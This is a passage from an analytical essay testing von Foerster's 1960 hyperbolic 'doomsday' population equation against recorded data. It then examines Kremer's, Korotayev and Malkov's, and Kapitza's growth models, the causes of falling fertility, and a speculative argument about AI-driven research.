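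Other natural scientists found the same pattern in the historical record. Fowler, a physicist at the University of Oklahoma, concluded from the estimates that the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population rather than to the population itself. He called this a "binary" theory, and its equation, dN/dt = aN², produces the simple hyperbola. His result supports von Foerster's description of the past, but it is only partly independent, because any curve fitted to the population of earlier centuries relies on many of the same reconstructions.

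The Los Angeles Times (1986) put world population at 4.9 billion in mid-1985, still about 9 percent above the curve. But it also reported that the growth rate had dropped from 1.7 to 1.6 percent between 1975 and 1985, while the curve's growth rate rose from 1.9 to 2.4 percent.

The United Nations chose 11 July 1987 as the date on which the world reached 5 billion people. Two months later Umpleby published a letter in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. He was right that the population was ahead of the equation, which gives 4.7 billion for that July and does not reach 5 billion until the autumn of 1989. But the lead had shrunk from about six years in 1974 to just over two. The 1987 article on the five billionth person said that the population was growing more slowly and predicted that growth would stop in about a hundred years. Both accounts were accurate, because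 Umpleby was comparing the size of the population with the curve, while the article described how fast it was growing.

Umpleby returned to the subject in 1990 with an article called *The Scientific Revolution in Demography*. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that a science sometimes replaces its whole framework, rather than improving it gradually, when the old one can't account for what researchers observe. Umpleby thought the dispute between demographers and natural scientists had many features of such a revolution. He also argued that the new theory satisfied the correspondence principle, which requires a new theory to agree with the old one wherever the old one worked. He saw a political side to the disagreement as well, since demographers assumed stability while the natural scientists saw instability.

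The hyperbolic law resembles ordinary exponential growth over a few decades, so the comparison has some merit. But a revolution also requires the new theory to succeed where the old one fails, and Umpleby's evidence for this was that the population had kept up with the curve. By 1990 that evidence was misleading, because the equation then implied growth of 2.7 percent a year, while the population was growing by about 1.7 percent.

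### The curve and the record side by side

The recorded figures below are rounded from the 2024 edition of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*. They are for mid-year, while the curve's values are for 1 January, a difference that matters only in the last rows. The recorded growth rate is a ten-year average centered on each date, except for 2025, which uses the latest yearly rate.

| Year | People on the curve (billions) | People recorded (billions) | Growth rate on the curve | Growth rate recorded |
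|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.23 | 53% | 0.9% |

Through 1990, the formula's population totals are fairly close to the recorded ones, but its growth rates are not. The errors in the totals are between 6 and 11 percent, not much worse than the 7 percent scatter of the original fit, and the 1990 error is the smallest. But between 1960 and 1990 the curve's growth rate nearly doubles, while the recorded rate falls.

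The fit appeared to improve in 1990 because the curve was rising much more steeply than the recorded population and was about to overtake it. A test comparing population levels would have given its best result in the early 1990s, even though the growth law had by then been failing for twenty years.

The growth law can be checked more directly, without a singularity date. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, the growth rate divided by the population should be constant. On von Foerster's curve, this ratio is about 0.53 percentage points of growth per billion people in both 1960 and 1990 (the exponent of 0.99 makes it rise very slightly). In the population record, it was about 0.65 in 1960, 0.54 in 1970, 0.40 in 1980 and 0.32 in 1990, and it is now about 0.1. The recorded ratio therefore matched the law only briefly, around 1970, as it fell.

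None of this contradicts the model's good fit to earlier centuries. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says the model agrees exceptionally well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. If he is right, the model stopped fitting at about the time von Foerster's data ended.

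### Two dates of departure

The population's growth rate stopped following the curve in the 1960s. It peaked at a little over 2.2 percent a year in 1963, stayed near 2 percent for the rest of the decade and then declined as families had fewer children. Hyperbolic growth requires the rate to rise as the population rises, but since the 1960s the rate has mostly fallen while the population has grown every year.

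The size of the population fell below the curve about thirty years later, near the end of 1993, at about 5.6 billion people. By coincidence, this was almost exactly halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday.

The delay occurred because the recorded population was already above the curve when its growth rate began to fall, and the curve had to close that gap before it could overtake. In mid-1960 the population was about 7 percent above the curve and growing faster than it, so the lead kept increasing for a while, even after the population's growth rate had peaked. By 1975 the lead was about 12 percent, and the two growth rates were equal at about 1.9 percent.

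After that the curve grew faster. From the middle of 1975 to the end of 1993 it rose by 55 percent while the population rose by 38 percent, which was just enough to cancel the lead. In general, the ratio of the recorded population to the curve changes each year by the difference between their growth rates:

d(ln R)/dt = r − 0.99/τ

Here R is the ratio, r is the recorded growth rate and τ is the remaining time. A gap of half a percentage point in the rates therefore takes years to produce a gap of a few percent in the levels.

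Sources differ slightly on when the crossing happened. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, puts the halfway point at 1994 and describes the population as still ahead of schedule then. Moffett (1994) gave a population of about 5.6 billion in the summer of that year, about 2 percent below the curve. These differences are unimportant. At the crossing, the curve was growing 3 percent a year and the population 1.5 percent, so a 1 percent error in the population count moves the date by about eight months.

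A cautious observer would have waited until early 1998, when the gap exceeded the 7 percent scatter of the original fit. The population had been more than 7 percent above the curve in the 1970s, but few people would have taken that as a reason to stop worrying about growth.

The slowdown of the 1990s surprised the United Nations as well. Smil (1998) recounts that its 1991 forecast put growth in the first half of the decade at 1.73 percent a year. In 1994 it cut this to 1.57 percent, and the next edition of its figures gave 1.48 percent. Later revisions have since raised the estimate to just under 1.6 percent. Demographers had underestimated growth in the 1940s and now overestimated it. Their errors were much smaller than that of von Foerster's equation, which implied average growth of about 2.9 percent a year for the same five years. Demographers could also correct their forecasts by changing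 the assumed birth rates, which the equation did not include.

By 1997 it was common knowledge that population growth was no longer accelerating. In Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and his colleagues thought the population, then 5.8 billion, might reach 10.6 billion but would probably never double again. On von Foerster's curve, it would double in about 15 years.

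The United Nations estimated that the world reached 6 billion people on 12 October 1999. According to E Magazine's *Now We Are Six*, the agency had originally set the date at 16 June but revised it because of lower birth rates. Von Foerster's curve had reached 6 billion nearly four years earlier, at the start of 1996, and it passed 7 billion in 2000 and 8 billion in 2003. The United Nations dates those last two totals to October 2011 and November 2022, so the population went from two years ahead of the curve in 1987 to nineteen years behind it in 2022.

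Willms, a mathematician at Bishop's University in Quebec, repeated the fit in 2010 with data since 1960 added and found that the data no longer supported the model. He replaced it with a curve that levels off. His conclusion was sound, but someone could have reached it around 1980 by checking the growth rate. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports both that growth peaked in the 1960s and that the formula worked until the 1990s.

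### 13 November 2026

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026). In an October retrospective on the article, *Science* had compared the equation's prediction of more than 25 billion people by 2020 with the real total. Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote there that the mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster had mistakenly treated a temporary demographic change as a timeless law. On 12 and 13 November, the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a "Doomsday Conference" about the limits of forecasting. A social scientist who remembered the date from the original article came up with the idea, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Weltuntergang am 13. November?*. Speakers at the Palais Springer Rothschild discussed antibiotic resistance, nuclear weapons and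 superintelligent computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). They also debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Some pointed to acid rain and the ozone layer, where alarming predictions led governments to act and the worst did not happen.

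## Why growth sped up with numbers, and why it stopped

Von Foerster and his co-authors never specified what their coalitions do that makes a population grow faster. Economists later gave a more concrete answer, which is that people have ideas. An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960, the year of the doomsday article, that a larger population therefore benefits from having more inventors. The political scientist Rein Taagepera built a similar argument into models of world population in the 1970s, and titled the first of his articles *Crisis around 2005 A.D.?*

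The best-known version is by the economist Michael Kremer. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) derived the hyperbolic law from one assumption about food and another about invention.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer began with what N people can produce on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · N^α

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1, so doubling the workers on the same land less than doubles the harvest. Output per person is A / N^(1−α). It rises as technology improves and falls as the population grows.

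The assumption about food comes from Malthus. Above some level of income the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. Better technology therefore makes people richer only for a while. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the long-run result as a larger but not significantly richer population. In the simplest version of Kremer's model the population adjusts at once, so income per person never changes. N^(1−α) must then rise in step with A, which means that

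growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α).

1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer's generous estimate of this share for a farming economy is one third, in which case a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is gN, where N is the population and g measures how inventive the average person is. In a footnote, Kremer cites Ted Baxter, the newsreader in an American television comedy, who planned to have six children in the hope that one of them would solve the world's population problem.

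Putting the two assumptions together gives

(dN/dt)/N = gN / (1 − α),

which is the simple hyperbolic law, dN/dt = aN², with a = g/(1 − α). If the population grows tenfold, ten times as many inventors raise its growth rate tenfold. Since there are also ten times as many people, the number added each year rises a hundredfold.

In this model, inventors help strangers, including those not yet born, because others can copy what they do, and nobody has to join a coalition. The model also gives a reason for the strong effect of population in von Foerster's fit, whereas the coalition argument suggested a weak one.

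However, it does not explain why the exponent k should be almost exactly 1. The economist Charles Jones had pointed out that the existing stock of technology might make further discoveries harder. Kremer considered a case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then varies roughly as N^(2/3), so k is 1.5. The curve still reaches infinity, but on a different date.

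### Five populations that could not learn from one another

Kremer first compared the growth rate of world population with its size in 37 periods, the earliest beginning a million years ago. A straight line through the points passes close to the origin, and the growth rate rises along it by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people. On the doomsday curve, it rises by 0.53.

The periods after 1900 have most of the influence on that line because growth rates before then were tiny. Kremer addressed this concern by averaging growth over very long periods. The population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. So growth sped up long before industry, but it did not follow the fitted line. If the population had grown at the fitted rate from the 170 million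 in Kremer's table for the year 1, it would have become infinite around 1120. Kremer points to setbacks such as the decline of Rome, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which his model cannot predict.

World totals also can't show that larger populations caused technology to advance. The same record could have arisen if each discovery made the next one easier and population grew in response. Kremer thought modern evidence contradicted this explanation. A feedback strong enough to reproduce the old record would have made technology grow eight times faster each time its level doubled, and nothing like that happened after 1945.

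For a more direct test, he needed populations of different sizes with no contact between them. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, leaving five regions almost completely cut off from one another until after 1492. If these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometer, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

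| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

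Those odds overstate the evidence. Kremer knew the order before he built the test, and a large region has advantages besides its inventors, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. His model also matches the Old World's actual density only with a growth coefficient about six times larger than the one from the world totals, and even then it predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density.

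Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* attributes the differences in technology to isolation. This explanation overlaps with Kremer's, since people in an isolated society have few others to learn from. But Tasmania is a problem for Kremer's version of the mechanism, because the Tasmanians had once made bone tools and lost the skill. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded in 2004 that the island's population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. In his account, population size affects how well a society retains techniques as well as how many it invents. The regional test therefore gives decent support to the idea that larger connected populations advance faster, but little support to the exact proportionality that produces a hyperbola.

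### A second curve, for output

Kremer's simplest model keeps everyone at the same income forever, so it has nothing to say about the world becoming richer. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, let income rise. They defined a surplus, S, as the yearly output per person above the $440 (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices) that would just keep the population constant. Their model has two equations:

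dN/dt = aSN and dS/dt = bNS.

A larger surplus means better food and health, so fewer people die and the population grows faster. More people have more ideas, which raise the surplus faster. Both quantities grow in proportion to the same product, NS, so they rise together, and from historical data the two authors estimated that about a million extra people went with each extra dollar of surplus. Once growth has gone far enough for the starting values not to matter, S is roughly proportional to N. The first equation then becomes dN/dt ∝ N², the simple hyperbola again. Total surplus output is S times N, so it varies as N², and its curve is

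C / (t₀ − t)².

World output should therefore follow a hyperbola with k = 2 and grow about twice as fast, in percent, as the population.

Korotayev and Malkov fitted such a curve to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output from 1 to 1973 CE. The curve accounts for 99.86 percent of the variation and becomes infinite on Saturday 23 July 2005. They joked that, with this data, von Foerster could have announced an economic doomsday too. A simple hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2014 accounts for 99.91 percent of the variation in population over the same period.

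Almost any steeply accelerating curve would score well on this measure, so these percentages are not decisive. A simple hyperbola also accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in output, with a singularity date of 1987, and a squared hyperbola accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in population, with a date of 2065. The pairing that the model predicts fits better by only a fraction of a percent, and the older figures are guesses that could easily be wrong by much more.

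The simulation of the full model needs similar caution. It starts in the year 1 with 231 million people and a surplus of $4.23, the small difference between a rough estimate of income ($444) and an assumed requirement ($440). It reportedly accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in both population and output. But with the printed constants, the equations run to infinity around 1600. The simulation probably used a slightly different value, since making a and b a fifth smaller moves the date to about 2000.

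Korotayev and Malkov's most useful contribution may be their historical argument that most of the world's people lived in a belt of societies across Eurasia and North Africa, where crops, livestock, the wheel and metalworking spread from one end to the other. By the first millennium BCE, ironworking could spread across the belt within a few centuries. Critics of the coalition argument could reasonably ask how the people of Hawaii, Tasmania and the Kalahari had ever acted as one player against nature. Korotayev and Malkov agree that they hadn't, but the hyperbola describes the growth of the Eurasian and North African network, and the few thousand people in Tasmania made no difference to the total.

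### The link that broke

In both models, more output leads to more people. That link had to weaken, because people can reproduce only so fast. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, income per person stays constant only if the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If land's share, 1 − α, is one third and the population grows at 2 percent a year, technological progress above about 0.7 percent a year makes people richer, because the population isn't growing fast enough to absorb the gains.

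Rising income first speeds up population growth by lowering the death rate. Korotayev and Malkov give the example of a country where life expectancy rises from 20 to 40 years. More women live through their childbearing years, so births per woman can also rise, as they did in Sierra Leone in the 1960s. At higher incomes, the death rate can't fall much further and couples begin to have fewer children. This demographic transition reverses the effect of income on growth.

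The reversal is clear in the world figures. From 1 to 1973 CE, the correlation between the surplus and the population's growth rate was 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. It disappeared around an income of $3,000 a head and was −0.95 above about $3,700. The correlations are weaker evidence about causes than their size suggests, because income has mostly risen and population growth mostly fallen since the 1970s, and any two steady trends correlate strongly.

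Kremer concluded that growth slows because of prosperity and falling fertility, "not to overpopulation and environmental collapse". He wrote this thirty years after the growth rate had peaked, and he took the effect of high income on births from existing studies instead of deriving it. So the model explains how a hyperbola can end peacefully, but it did not predict the date. (The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, whose model comes in the next section, did not think that income was the cause at all.)

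The average number of children per woman has fallen by more than half since the mid-1960s, when it was about five. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reporting on the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), gives 4.8 for 1970. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the average at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 at present. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

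Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate in *Terra Incognita* that world fertility is probably below replacement this year for the first time. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their figures as at most 2.19 births per woman, against the 2.20 needed worldwide. The two economists admit that this gap is within measurement error.

### Why couples had fewer children

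Demographers agree far more on the likely causes of the slowdown than on how much each one mattered. The main ones are schooling, contraception, better child survival and the move to cities.

One explanation for falling birth rates is that more children survived. Parents who expect to lose two children out of five have more births than parents who expect to lose none. This fits most poor countries, where deaths fell before births did. In France, however, births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, while many children were still dying. Better survival also can't explain by itself why population growth slowed. If couples had only stopped having the extra births needed to make up for children who died, they would have raised as many children as before, and the population would have kept growing at about the same rate. They must also have come to want smaller families.

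The evidence that schooling lowers fertility is stronger. Women with more education have fewer children in nearly every country, and some reforms that kept girls in school longer also delayed their first births. Schooling raises what a woman can earn, so she gives up more income when she looks after children. It also makes each child more expensive if parents expect to pay for education. Yet Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women, which we would not expect if fertility depended simply on women's own schooling.

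Contraception has the best experimental support as an explanation for falling births. Starting in 1977, health workers in part of the Matlab district of Bangladesh delivered contraceptives to women at home, and births fell noticeably more there than in similar villages nearby. But families in France and the United States were small long before modern contraceptives existed. Contraceptives make it much easier for couples to have the number of children they want, but they don't fully explain that number.

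Of the four explanations for falling birth rates, urbanization has the weakest case. Urban families are smaller, and children who could help on a farm are mostly an expense in a city. But cities also have more schools, clinics and jobs for women, so the effect of city living itself is hard to isolate. Birth rates also fell quickly in Bangladesh and China while most people there still lived in villages.

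Ansley Coale, who criticized von Foerster in 1961, later directed a large province-by-province study of falling births in Europe. His team found no level of income, child mortality or schooling at which births regularly began to fall. In the most recent work, according to Qazinform, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also considered housing costs, economic insecurity, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and none seemed enough alone to explain the decline. The evidence that falling births ended hyperbolic growth is therefore much better than the evidence about why births fell.

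### Did anyone heed the warning?

The birth rate has fallen by about half, as the 1960 article proposed. The Hindustan Times comes close to crediting the article for this when it describes the prediction as an example of a warning that can prompt action, but it gives no instance of anyone acting on the warning.

The article is unlikely to have done much to slow world population growth, which peaked only three years after it appeared. Some of that peak was a rebound from the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, but three years is still very little time for an article to change how many children people have across the world. Fertility was already falling in several countries. Japan's had halved between 1947 and 1957, and the American baby boom had peaked in 1957.

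Family-planning programs are a more plausible cause. India began a national program in 1952, eight years before the article, and South Korea followed in 1962. Most international funding came after 1965, and the United Nations set up its population fund in 1969. World fertility fell by about 0.07 births per woman a year between 1970 and 1990, more than twice as fast as it has since. That timing is consistent with the programs having worked, but schooling and incomes were also rising then.

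Researchers still dispute how much the programs contributed. The demographer John Bongaarts credited them with a substantial share of the decline in poor countries, while the economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that births mostly depended on how many children couples wanted. The trial in Matlab shows that a well-run program can reduce births, but not what share of the world's decline came from programs.

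China came nearest to building a peoplo-stat. Song Jian, a missile engineer trained in control theory, made projections that helped persuade its leaders to adopt the one-child policy in 1980. Chinese fertility had already fallen within a decade from nearly six births per woman to fewer than three, under an earlier campaign for late marriage and fewer births. Neither the policy nor the campaign has any known connection to von Foerster.

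Widespread alarm about population probably reduced births somewhat by helping family-planning programs get funding. The doomsday article was one small part of that alarm. Nobody has identified a law, budget or clinic that would not have existed without it, so no measurable effect can be credited to it, though it may still have had some influence. The population also has not reached the steady level that von Foerster and his coauthors wanted, because the death rate has fallen along with the birth rate.

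### Scott Alexander's cancelled singularity

If ideas come from people, a break in population growth should also affect technology and the economy. The writer Scott Alexander made this argument in 2019, crediting most of it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and calling it very speculative. For most of history, the time the world economy took to double shrank along a fairly straight line that pointed to zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking. On Alexander's account, the singularity was "cancelled" then because the population, and with it the supply of inventors, had stopped accelerating.

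He also suggested that the Industrial Revolution marked the time when output began to grow faster than people could multiply, rather than a shift of the economy onto a new and faster path. From then on, extra output went into higher incomes and machines instead of more people. Machines such as tractors can replace workers in a field but can't invent anything, so the loop that had driven the acceleration gradually stopped working.

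(Alexander attributes the growth law based on inventors to von Foerster, but it is Kremer's.)

The weak point in this half of the argument is that in Kremer's simple model, as Kremer says, technology keeps accelerating after population growth begins to decline. Technology's growth rate in the model depends on the number of people, not on how fast that number is growing. There are about 2.7 times as many people now as in 1960, so technology should be advancing about 2.7 times as fast. Technology has not kept accelerating, even though the number of researchers has risen much faster than the population.

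Alexander can answer this by assuming, as Jones did and as he himself suggests, that ideas get harder to find. Technology's growth rate then settles at a multiple of the population's growth rate, so a slowdown in population growth does slow technological growth. But the same assumption implies that with a constant population, technological growth would gradually fade rather than stay steady as he describes. *The End of Economic Growth* (2022) finds that in standard growth models, living standards stagnate if the population shrinks.

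Korotayev and Malkov's curve for output fits until 1973, ten years after population growth had peaked, so the historical evidence doesn't show a single break in 1960. For much earlier periods, the records of population and output agree partly because, according to Hanson (2000), the economic historian Brad DeLong used population growth to estimate income for a long gap in his series of world output.

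The second half of Alexander's argument concerns machines that can invent. If artificial intelligence could do research, money could again buy more researchers. Faster progress would produce more money, more machines and still faster progress, even if the machines were no cleverer than people. A short calculation gives the condition for this to work. Suppose research effort rises as A^s when technology improves, and that the progress made per unit of effort falls as A^h because ideas get harder. The growth rate of technology then varies as

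A^(s − h),

and it speeds up only if s is greater than h. In Kremer's farming world, s was about 3, since each 1 percent of progress supported 3 percent more people. The demographic transition removed that response. If a fixed share of output went into machine researchers at a constant price, s would be about 1. Kremer offers an illustrative calculation that puts h at 0.6, which would leave room for acceleration, but the number rests on rough averages and a value above 1 would reverse the answer.

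A more serious difficulty is that the calculation treats research as one task that enough machines can perform. Much of research is waiting for experiments, building equipment and testing things on living bodies. If machines did nine tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, discoveries would come ten times faster, but growth would not keep accelerating after that one-time gain. Alexander accepted that some bottleneck would eventually appear. His argument works only if it appears late, after machines have taken over nearly every step, and the history of population can't show whether it would.

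## Kapitza's model and others that replace infinity with a transition

In the simplest equations of Kremer and of Korotayev and Malkov, the population still goes to infinity, so falling births have to be added separately. Sergei Kapitza, a Russian physicist known in his country as a television presenter of science, changed the formula itself so that the population passes through the critical date and levels off. He modelled the world's population as a whole, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. *A mathematical model for global population growth* (Kapitza, 1992) presented a first version, in which the population levels off at 15 billion, and he kept revising the model into the twenty-first century.

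### One more constant

Kapitza took the exponent k to be exactly 1, since he thought that von Foerster's margin of ± 0.009 claimed more accuracy than the data allowed. On the simple hyperbola N = C/(t₀ − t), the number of people added each year is

dN/dt = C / (t₀ − t)².

Kapitza kept this from becoming infinite at t₀ by adding a constant:

dN/dt = C / ((t₁ − t)² + θ²).

The cutoff time θ is measured in years. The date is now written t₁ because the population no longer becomes infinite then. The yearly increase reaches its maximum, C/θ², at t₁ and then declines symmetrically.

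The population is the sum of all the yearly increases. Let x = (t₁ − t)/θ, which is the remaining time in units of θ. Then dN = −(C/θ) · dx/(1 + x²), and the integral of −1/(1 + x²) is a standard function, the arccotangent. The population was close to zero in the distant past, so there is nothing to add to it:

N(t) = (C/θ) · arccot((t₁ − t)/θ).

In Kapitza's model, population is proportional to an arccotangent, which is an angle. The angle grows as it would for someone standing beside a long, straight road and turning their head to follow a car moving at a steady speed. The watcher's head hardly turns while the car is far away, turns fastest as the car passes, and slows again as the car drives off. In the end it has turned through half a circle, an angle of π. The car passes at t₁, and θ is the watcher's distance from the road.

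Since the full angle is π, the population approaches the limit

N∞ = πC/θ,

and it is exactly half of that at t₁. Long before t₁, the arccotangent of x is nearly 1/x, which gives back the simple hyperbola C/(t₁ − t).

The date can also drop out of the equation altogether, leaving a growth law that depends only on the number of people:

dN/dt = (C/θ²) · sin²(πN/N∞).

For a small population, this growth rate is very nearly N²/C, the hyperbolic law. It is largest when the population is half of N∞ and zero when the population reaches N∞. Like Verhulst's logistic equation, Kapitza's has a ceiling, but a population far below it grows hyperbolically instead of exponentially.

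### A human lifetime as the limit

A hyperbola has no characteristic time like the doubling time of an exponential curve, a property Kapitza called self-similarity. Its growth time (one divided by the growth rate) always equals the time left until the singularity. But people have a characteristic time, because they need years to grow up and have children. Kapitza argued that the hyperbola must break down when its growth time becomes comparable with a human life, and he added θ to represent that life.

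This is a good argument for having a cutoff, but it gives only a rough idea of how long it should be. Kapitza got θ = 42 years by fitting his curve, and acknowledged that the value came mainly from recent data on the slowdown. He then argued that 42 years was plausible as a human lifetime, comparing it with a world life expectancy of 40 years, although life expectancy in the mid-1990s was about 65. Elsewhere he used half of θ, 21 years, as the average lifetime over all of history. The population limit depends on θ. With his value of C, a θ of 28 years (roughly the average age of mothers when they give birth) would put the limit at 21 billion people, and a θ of 65 years would put it at 9 billion.

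The same constant let him repair the other end of the formula, where von Foerster and his coauthors had found Adam living 200 billion years ago. Kapitza assumed that the population must always have grown by at least one person every θ years, so that for early humans

dN/dt = N²/C + 1/θ.

The model's population curve reaches zero about 4.4 million years ago. It also gives about 100,000 early humans 1.6 million years ago, which matches an estimate by the paleontologist Yves Coppens. Kapitza was encouraged that one value of θ gave sensible answers at both ends of the curve. But the starting date varies only with the square root of θ, so any value from 20 to 65 years puts it between 3 and 5.5 million years ago. Most current estimates put the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees earlier than that.

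He also found that history divides into eleven cycles, each about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. The first lasted a million years and the last 42 years, and about 9 billion people lived through each. Kapitza saw these as real phases of development, corresponding to periods such as the Neolithic and the Middle Ages. However, the hyperbola gives equal numbers wherever the cycles begin. As the remaining time shrinks from τ₁ to τ₂, people live a total of C · ln(τ₁/τ₂) years, which depends only on the ratio of the two times. A ratio of 2.7 gives 186 billion years of life, or about 9 billion lives of 21 years each. The only independent evidence for the cycles is that historians' periods get shorter towards the present, and historians would probably divide the recent past more finely anyway because they know more about it.

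### Fourteen billion, then twelve

In 1996 Kapitza preferred the constants C = 1.86 × 10¹¹, t₁ = 2007 and θ = 42 years. C/θ is then 4.43 billion people, and the limit is π times that, or 13.9 billion.

For 2007 the angle is π/2, so the curve gives a population of 6.96 billion, growing by C/θ² = 105 million a year. The United Nations' current figures imply about 6.76 billion people that year and an average increase of 85 million a year during the decade. For 2025 the angle is arccot(−18/42), or 1.976, and the curve gives 8.75 billion and an increase of 89 million. The recorded figures are 8.23 billion and about 70 million. The curve's population is 3 percent too high in 2007 and 6 percent too high in 2025, and its yearly increase is roughly a quarter too high in both years.

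Kapitza's error of 6 percent after three decades is respectable, but the United Nations projection he printed for comparison, 8.5 billion people in 2025, was off by only 3 percent. He remarked that demographers had been revising their projections upwards for decades, which suggested that his higher numbers were safer. Since then, the revisions have mostly been downward.

The curve does worse on the past it was supposed to summarize. Its growth rate peaks in 1989 at 0.725/θ, or 1.7 percent a year, whereas the recorded rate peaked in 1963 at 2.2 percent. A single constant fixes both the height and the width of the peak, so the curve's growth rate can't rise and fall as sharply as the recorded rate did. The curve is also 12 percent above the population Kapitza listed for 1950. He put the losses from the two world wars at 10 percent of the world's population, which would account for most of that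 gap, but the usual estimates of deaths are less than half that.

He also tried other values of θ. The table below lists six of his versions, with the 2025 figures worked out from his constants. (Kapitza's printed date for the first version is 1998, but his other figures for it fit only 1988.)

| Limit (billions) | θ (years) | t₁ | People in 1990 (billions) | People in 2025 (billions) | Added in 2025 (millions) |
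|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 1988 | 5.26 | 7.1 | 41 |
| 13 | 45 | 2005 | 5.14 | 8.2 | 76 |
| 14 | 42 | 2007 | 5.25 | 8.7 | 89 |
| 15 | 40 | 2010 | 5.26 | 9.2 | 104 |
| 18 | 33 | 2017 | 5.23 | 10.7 | 169 |
| 25 | 25 | 2022 | 5.31 | 13.5 | 316 |
| Recorded | | | 5.33 | 8.2 | about 70 |

In 1990 all six curves were within 4 percent of one another, and Kapitza thought that even recent population figures were accurate only to 3 to 5 percent. Total population could therefore hardly show whether the limit was 10 billion or 25 billion. The curves differed more in their yearly increase, which in 1990 ranged from 59 million on the first to 121 million on the last. The real increase of about 90 million favored a limit of 13 to 15 billion. The curve with a limit of 13 billion has been the most accurate of the six.

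Kapitza lowered his forecasts as growth slowed. In a paper written after 2002, he moved t₁ to 2000, raised θ to 45 years and cut the limit to between 10 and 12 billion. *Scaling in modelling global population growth* kept the same range. If the 6 billion people of 2000 were half of the final number, C is about 172 billion, and the curve gives a population of 7.9 billion in 2025, growing by 65 million a year. Both numbers are within about 7 percent of the recorded figures. This forecast is better than the earlier one, but it covers a shorter period and was made when more of the slowdown was already visible.

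A defect of all these versions is that the population can never shrink, because the yearly increase is a positive number divided by a positive number. Kapitza himself wrote that the rich countries were demographically "doomed" unless their birth rates recovered, and cited a United Nations forecast of only 9 billion people in 2300. The United Nations now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline. Kapitza's later curve gives almost the same population for 2085, 10.1 billion, but has it still growing by about 19 million people a year.

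### The whole system, not resources

Kapitza argued that his equation, in which growth depends on N², applies only to humanity as a connected whole. Demographers had generally treated world population as the sum of national populations, with no dynamics of its own. If the world split into two equal halves with no contact, and each grew by the square of its own population divided by C, each half would add (N/2)²/C people a year. Together they would add N²/2C, half as many as the united world. For the same reason, the equation cannot forecast the population of a single country such as France.

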